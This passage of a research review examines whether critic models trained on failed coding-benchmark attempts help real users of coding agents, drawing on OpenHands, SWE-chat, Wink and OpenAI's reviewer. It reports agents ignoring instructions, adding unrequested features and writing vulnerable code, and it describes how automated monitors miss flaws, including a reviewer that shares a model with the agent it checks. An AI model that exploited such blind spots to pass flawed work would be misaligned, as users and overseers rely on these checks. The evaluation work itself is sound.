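The results concern the bugs agents notice, which may differ from the bugs they write. If agents overlook the same problems when writing as when searching, their patches will leave many inputs unhandled, and a critic built on a similar model will tend to miss these flaws. The low scores in Foresight-SWE are consistent with this. Training on what maintainers fixed could push a critic towards the bugs people care about, but penalising all its other findings as false alarms would teach it not to report real bugs that maintainers ignored.

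### What collections of test failures leave out

A collection of failed attempts contains only flaws that its tests can detect, so few of them violate requirements that nobody wrote down. The pytest change, for example, did what its author intended, and no test at the time used conda. Wide tests sometimes cover unwritten requirements, but only by accident, and the label doesn't show whether the agent could have known about them. Pairs of pull requests are a better source of these flaws, because Patel and colleagues kept only defects that they judged an agent could have anticipated.

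Tests catch almost no maintainability problems. In the to-do program, an agent might copy all of `parse_date` into `add.py` and correct both the copy and the original. Every test would pass, and only someone reading the code would object that the next person to change how dates work must remember to update both. People seem to be better than agents at finding such problems, since human reviewers in CRBugBench caught relatively more of them. That benchmark leaves out pure style and naming complaints, so refusals like those in METR's study are a more direct source of maintainability flaws.

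Code with a security flaw can pass every test because it works normally for honest users. Patel and colleagues set their filter to keep security repairs even when no ordinary user would notice a defect. Still, only 5 of the 212 defects in their benchmark count as critical, a category that also includes data loss and corruption. They point to SecureVibeBench, which tests whether agents repeat vulnerabilities that developers once introduced, but it covers only C and C++. A critic trained on ordinary test failures would have seen very few examples of working code that lets an attacker in.

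Benchmarks run their tests immediately, so they miss slow regressions, which break something that worked but go unnoticed for weeks or months. Some of these depend on a setup that the test machine doesn't have, and others return wrong answers that nobody checks for a while. Collecting them from agents' own merged work means waiting a median of 88 days for a defect to surface, and many agents will have been replaced by then. Foresight-SWE avoids the wait by giving new agents old tasks, but it can detect only the defects that developers once introduced.

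## Do critics trained on benchmark failures work for real users?

A critic trained only on benchmark attempts did no better than chance at predicting whether real users kept an agent's work, in what seems to be the only direct test. But that critic was small and also poor at judging benchmark attempts. Whether people keep code is also an imperfect measure of its quality, since they sometimes keep faulty code and throw away sound code. A stronger benchmark-trained critic might still be useful to real users.

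### Cutting a session into segments

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who develop the OpenHands scaffold, tested whether critics trained on benchmark failures work for real users in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, using 38,241 conversations between OpenHands agents and their users. A benchmark attempt has one request and one verdict, but in a real conversation the user keeps adding requests and correcting earlier work, and there is no test to check whether the result is right.

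They therefore cut each conversation into segments. A segment starts with a user message and ends when the agent says it has finished. In the to-do program, a user might ask for dates without a year to move forward, then point out that short month names don't work, then ask the agent to commit the result. That makes three segments. The average conversation has about four. A benchmark attempt is a single segment, so one critic can process both kinds of data.

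In place of a test verdict, Wang and colleagues used two signs of success. One is whether somebody merged the pull request that contains the work. This label is crude, because every segment linked to the request gets the same one, even if a later segment replaced the code. The other is code survival, which they calculate for each segment:

survival = (lines from the segment's commits that remain in the final merged change) / (all lines that those commits added or modified).

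Suppose the agent makes two commits in a segment. The first has 40 lines, and 30 are still there when the pull request is merged. The second has 10 lines, and all of them remain. Survival is then (30 + 10) / (40 + 10) = 0.8. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of training on this number. In the strict version, only a survival of exactly 1 counts as success, so this segment fails. In the rounded version, anything from 0.5 up counts, so it succeeds. In the third, the critic is trained to predict the fraction itself.

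Only 5,349 of the 151,837 segments, or about 4 percent, have a survival label. Computing the label requires a commit that software can trace to the segment, for example through the message Git prints when the agent commits. When the evidence was ambiguous, the researchers left the segment unlabelled. Merge labels are only slightly more common, at 6 percent.

Many segments probably have no code to trace. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to log their work with coding agents. The most common specific request, at 18.2 percent of prompts, was to explain existing code or behaviour. In a quarter of the sessions, people wrote all the committed code themselves.

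### Twenty-four rubrics

To get some use out of the other 96 percent, Wang and colleagues gave every segment a second kind of label, which they call Critic Rubrics. These are 24 features that a reader can judge from the record of the segment and the user's next message:

- Thirteen describe faults in the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests, repeating a failed action at least three times or adding features that nobody asked for.
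- Nine describe the user's reply, including its general mood and whether the user corrects the agent, complains or asks it to undo its work.
- Two describe trouble with the infrastructure, one for outside causes and one for problems that the agent created earlier.

OpenAI's o3 model filled in the rubrics without seeing whether the code survived. The researchers then trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to predict both the rubrics and the outcome. The trained critic takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 for o3, so it can run while a user is working. It reproduces o3's labels fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.78, but no human checked the o3 labels used in that comparison.

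### What happened without real-world data

For the comparison, Wang and colleagues trained one critic only on 4,238 attempts at SWE-Gym, Pan and colleagues' collection of Python tasks. They tested it on 1,547 held-out real segments, 1,083 of which had a survival label. The table shows each critic's AUC for the outcome it learned to predict, where 0.5 is chance. The last column shows how often the critic picked a passing attempt out of eight attempts at a SWE-bench task, counting only the 148 mixed-outcome tasks.

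| Training data | AUC, merge | AUC, survival | Best of 8 on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym only | 0.48 | 0.45 | 45.6% |
| With real data, merge labels | 0.64 | | 57.1% |
| With real data, merge labels and rubrics | 0.58 | | 72.1% |
| With real data, survival labels | | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| With real data, strict survival and rubrics | | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| With real data, rounded survival and rubrics | | 0.54 | 72.1% |
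| With real data, survival fraction and rubrics | | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The benchmark-trained critic accepted almost every real segment, so it would have given users almost no warnings. The best critic trained with real data was useful but far from reliable. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about a fifth of the segments and that roughly two thirds of those flags were right, meaning that some of the code did not survive. Flagging segments at random would have been right about 46 percent of the time.

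Wang and colleagues conclude that passing tests is different from succeeding with real users, and that a critic needs real-world data. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) gives two practical reasons. Users' goals change during a session, and success often depends on whether the work passes review and is merged into the project.

The number of labels doesn't explain the gap. The full training set has 36 times as many segments as SWE-Gym supplied, but most of them carry only rubrics. The critic trained on survival labels without rubrics used just 4,266 of those labels plus the 4,238 SWE-Gym verdicts, yet its AUC was 0.65, compared with 0.45 for the critic trained on SWE-Gym alone. Sampling error is also too small to explain the gap. With 1,083 segments, the margin of error around a chance AUC of 0.5 is roughly 0.035, or somewhat more because several segments can come from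 one conversation.

But training on real data did not guarantee a good critic. Two of the versions trained on it scored 0.51 and 0.54 on survival, hardly better than guessing, and they differed from the best version only in how they treated partial survival. The paper also presents survival as a better training signal than merging, citing AUCs of 0.69 for survival and 0.58 for merging, both from critics that used rubrics. Without rubrics the scores were 0.65 and 0.64, so the advantage may have more to do with how well each label combines with rubrics.

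### Was the benchmark-trained critic simply weak?

The critic did poorly even on SWE-bench. Its AUC on SWE-bench attempts was 0.59, and when it chose among eight attempts it did 12.3 points worse than random choice. A critic that understood benchmark failures but not real sessions should do well on SWE-bench. This critic seems to have learned little about benchmark failures, so it can hardly have carried much knowledge of them over to real users.

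Other critics have learned much more from the same source. The older critic by Pan and colleagues was trained on even fewer SWE-Gym trajectories, yet its AUC on SWE-bench Verified was above 0.75 when Shum and colleagues tested it. The attempts came from different agents, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but Pan and colleagues used a model eight times as large, and a 4-billion-parameter model may be too small to learn to judge long attempts from so few examples. The small critic also chose worse from eight attempts than from two (45.6 percent compared with 49.2), much like the critics with little training data in Shum and colleagues' study.

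The OpenHands developers had themselves built a stronger critic a year earlier. Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on benchmark attempts to score every step of a run. The last step of a run gets a target of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and each earlier step gets 0.99 times the target of the step after it:

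r_t = 0.99 × r_{t+1}.

In a passing run of 100 steps, the first step has a target of about 0.37, while every step of a failing run has a target of 0. Choosing among five attempts with this critic raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6 to 66.4 percent. Wang expected that such a critic could generalise to everyday work, given enough data. The 2026 paper doesn't report testing the older model on real segments, although that model is public. Such a test would have shown whether a benchmark-trained critic that works on benchmarks also fails with users.

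*SWE-Critix* would be an even better candidate. Its developers trained it on 28 times as many trajectories as the SWE-Gym critic, designed it for situations where no tests exist, and have released the model. But so far they have tested it only on attempts by the agent that also produced its training data, and they don't mention sessions with real users in their plans for further work.

### What survival leaves out

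Survival can also rate a patch differently from a benchmark. In the to-do program, patch B moves "5 March" to next year but forgets "5 Mar", so it fails the benchmark. In a real session, the user notices and sends another message, and the agent adds a few lines for short month names. Every line from the first segment is still there at the merge, so its survival is 1 and the critic is trained to treat the work as fine. Survival falls only when somebody removes or rewrites code, so it doesn't penalise missing code. This matters because partial fixes are among the more common mistakes in failed attempts.

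Sound code can also get a low score for harmless reasons. The calculation matches lines by file, type of change and text, so if the user asks to move a correct function to another file, all of its lines count as lost. Because the measurement stops at the merge, a latent defect like the one in pytest would not lower the score.

We can use the rubrics to see how much the two kinds of outcome differ. For each fault, Wang and colleagues compared the success rates of segments with and without it. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

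| Fault or reply | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the user's intention | −25 | −16 | −5 |
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | +1 |
| Too little testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Repeated a failed action | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| Too little debugging | −18 | −15 | +2 |
| Too little analysis of existing code | −15 | −15 | −4 |
| User asks to remove or undo work | No user reply | No user reply | −13 |

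Faults that strongly predict failure on benchmarks are very weak predictors of success in real sessions, and repeated actions are even associated with slightly better outcomes. That may help explain why the SWE-Gym critic scored a little below chance on survival. If it had learned to treat repeated actions as a sign of failure, it would have given lower scores to segments that did slightly better than average. The difference between benchmarks and real sessions is largest for repeated actions and second largest for incomplete implementations, which survival can't detect if the user gets the agent to finish the work later.

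Noisy labels alone probably can't produce this pattern. If a random share e of the labels were wrong, every true difference would shrink by a factor of

1 − 2e.

Reducing the effect of a misunderstood intention from 25 points to 5 would require 40% of the labels to be wrong (e = 0.4). Even a perfect critic could then reach an AUC of only about 0.6 when successes and failures are equally common, but the best critic reached 0.69. This is only a rough check, because it assumes that misunderstandings are as serious in real sessions as on benchmarks and that o3 recognises them equally well in both. Still, it suggests that survival and test results measure partly different things.

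Independent data also suggest that the code users keep is not necessarily secure. Baumann and colleagues measured survival as the share of the agent's code that reached the user's commits, not counting lines that the agent itself had rewritten. Survival averaged 65.4 percent overall, 69.9 percent in sessions where the agent wrote at least 99 percent of the committed code, and 62.6 percent where people and agents wrote it together. But an automated security scanner found about 3.2 times as many new vulnerabilities per committed line in the sessions with higher survival. Baumann and colleagues note that people who leave everything to the agent may check its work less closely. A critic trained to predict survival would learn to rate code from these sessions highly, despite the additional vulnerabilities.

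Survival contains some information about quality. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a coding agent on 3,673 real segments whose code had survived completely, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 46.6 to 50.4 percent. Training on the same number of randomly chosen segments gave 46.2 percent. When their critic chose the segments instead, the agent reached 47.8 percent, only six tasks more than before fine-tuning. The survival label was therefore considerably more useful than the critic's prediction, at least for choosing training examples.

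### Can one agent's failures stand in for another's?

Critics trained on benchmarks usually learn from the attempts of one or two models, while real users work with many. Wang and colleagues tested their critics on attempts by two agents, one running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the gain over random choice in percentage points.

| Training data | Sonnet 4.5, best of 4 | Opus 4.5, best of 4 | Both together, best of 8 |
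|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| With real data, survival labels | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| With real data, strict survival and rubrics | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |

On Sonnet's attempts, the critic trained only on SWE-Gym matched the best critic trained with real data. On Opus's attempts it made results worse, but so did the critic trained on real data without rubrics. Switching to another agent caused at least as much trouble here as switching from benchmarks to real users. Wang and colleagues argue that rubrics train a critic to detect faults that all agents share instead of quirks of one model. That is plausible, but each single-agent result covers at most 148 tasks and has a standard error of about 4 points or more, so the gains of 2.6 and 3.9 points could easily be due to chance.

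The last column is harder to interpret. The best critic gained 15.9 points when the eight attempts came from both agents, but no more than 3.9 when they all came from one. A critic could get this result by recognising which agent made an attempt and preferring the stronger agent. The scores in the earlier table fit that explanation surprisingly well. Two very different critics both scored 45.6 percent and three others scored between 72.1 and 73.8, as if the first two mostly picked the weaker agent's attempts and the other three mostly picked the stronger agent's. For this to be true, the two agents' scores would have to differ by about 27 points on these 148 tasks, or 8 points on the full benchmark, which is believable for these models.

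If this is right, the benchmark-trained critic's score of 45.6 percent may reflect a preference for the wrong agent more than bad judgement of individual attempts, and the best critic's score overstates its ability for the same reason. However, when the critic instead reads the attempts one at a time and accepts the first that scores above 0.5, the SWE-Gym critic beats random choice by 12.9 points. This is strange for a critic that otherwise chooses so badly, and the paper doesn't explain it. Counting how often each critic picked each agent's attempts would resolve most of this uncertainty.

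*Steer, Don't Solve* provides more encouraging evidence. Its critics read an unfinished attempt every five or ten steps and give the agent brief strategic advice. In one experiment, a critic with 8 billion parameters, trained only on attempts by the model CWM-32B, advised two other agents. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Next-80B improved from 20.0 to 23.6 percent and Qwen3-32B from 8.8 to 11.4 percent, gains of 3.6 and 2.6 points, or 18 and 13 tasks. A critic trained on attempts by both CWM-32B and Qwen3-Next produced more balanced gains of 5.2 and 5.0 points.

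The critic trained on both models helped four agents from other developers even more, with gains of 10 to 16 points. Some of the improvement came from agents submitting patches more often. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch in only 36 percent of its runs without the critic and 83 percent with it. The critic's instructions include a reminder about the step limit, so a large part of that agent's 16-point gain may have little to do with finding mistakes. The o3-mini result is better evidence because that agent already submitted a patch in 99.4 percent of runs and still gained 10.4 points. An untrained critic with 4 billion parameters added only 1.4 points, while the same model added 8.6 after training on the example critiques, so pausing for advice was not enough by itself.

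However, these critics learned to imitate Claude Opus 4.6's comments rather than to predict test verdicts, and the researchers kept those comments whether or not the attempt succeeded. The results therefore show that general advice about strategy can transfer between agents, which is easier than recognising whether another agent's finished patch is wrong. The evaluation tasks were also close to the training data. According to the model's page, *Qwen3 8B Critic SFT*, the training tasks came from Matplotlib, SymPy and moto. SWE-bench Verified includes other tasks from Matplotlib and SymPy. On 300 tasks in other programming languages, both Qwen agents gained 2 points.

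Faults also differ between models in real use. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports on the coding assistant that Meta's engineers use. The assistant ignored or strayed from instructions in 18.7 percent of sessions with Sonnet 4.5 and 13.2 percent with Opus 4.5, but it got stuck in loops more often with Opus (3.6 percent compared with 2.2). The engineers may have given the two models different work. But if the models themselves differ, a critic trained on one model's failures would have learned from the wrong mix of faults for users who switch to the other.

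### Critics that already work with real users

Wink, a critic in daily use, needed no training on benchmark failures. Nanda and colleagues read hundreds of sessions that engineers had marked with a "dislike", grouped the faults, and wrote prompts that let an existing language model recognise each one. Wink found at least one fault in 29 percent of about 43,000 sessions from five weeks. The most common was failing to follow instructions, at 16 percent, followed by repeated errors in using tools, at 14 percent. Benchmark attempts contain few examples of failing to follow instructions, since the agent gets one request and nobody objects or adds conditions along the way.

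When Wink detects a fault, it sends the agent a correction that the user doesn't see. A language model judged that the agent recovered in 91 percent of the sessions with a single correction. The researchers checked some of these judgements by hand and found that about one in seven verdicts of "recovered" was wrong, which would lower the rate to around 78 percent if no recoveries were missed. Some agents would also have recovered without help. The 15-day trial gives a better comparison because only half of the traffic had Wink. With Wink, tool errors, the amount of text the models processed and the number of times engineers had to step in all fell significantly. These measures don't show whether the final code was correct, but the trial does show that a critic can help real users. No published test has yet shown this for a critic trained on benchmark failures.

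OpenAI trains its code reviewer specifically for review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain why the checker that supplies rewards during training is the wrong tool to give to users. During training, a false alarm does little harm and the checker can use extra information about the task. A reviewer for users often has to work from an incomplete description, and people stop reading it if too many of its comments are wrong. The researchers want a comment to appear only if its expected value is positive:

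p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm) > 0,

where p is the chance that the comment is right. Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm costs another 5 in lost concentration. If a real bug would have cost an hour, a comment is worthwhile when p is above 0.23. If it would have cost only 15 minutes, p has to be above 0.75. At the rates of the final *SWE-Critix* critic, with one patch in ten flawed, about a third of the alarms would be right. That would be good enough for the serious bug but not for the minor one. A critic can therefore rank benchmark attempts well and still annoy its users.

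OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments. The figure was 46 percent for pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent and 53 percent for those written by people. The reviewer and Codex use the same underlying model, so they may miss some of the same problems. The reviewer also found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex's code than in human code, and its share for Codex's code fell faster when the researchers gave it less time to reason. People may also follow up less carefully on code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues interpret the figures as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code.

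These numbers show that developers often find the comments worth acting on, but not whether failed benchmark attempts would be good training data for such a reviewer, because Trębacz and colleagues don't compare reviewers trained on different sources. OpenHands has also released its critic, which users can run in the command-line tool to decide when an attempt is good enough. But OpenHands used SWE-bench to measure the improvements it reports from choosing attempts and stopping early, so we don't yet know whether even the critic trained on real sessions makes users' work better.

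### A fairer test

The models and data for a better test are already public. Researchers could take segments from SWE-chat, or from the GitHub sessions in *AgentLogs*, and run several critics on them, including *SWE-Critix*, the older 32-billion-parameter OpenHands critic and the newer small one. Developers would need to judge by hand whether the code in each segment did what the user had asked at that point, because measuring which code survives doesn't show what code is missing. The researchers would also need to calculate the AUC separately for each agent, so that critics couldn't score well by recognising which agent wrote the code.

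About 400 segments, half of them flawed, would be enough for a first answer. The margin of error around chance would be roughly 0.06, so an AUC of 0.65 would be clearly better than chance. If the large critics did well, the SWE-Gym critic's poor result would be due to its size and training. If they also scored around 0.5, despite doing well on benchmark attempts by the same agents, that would be much stronger evidence that critics learn the wrong things for real use from failed benchmark attempts.
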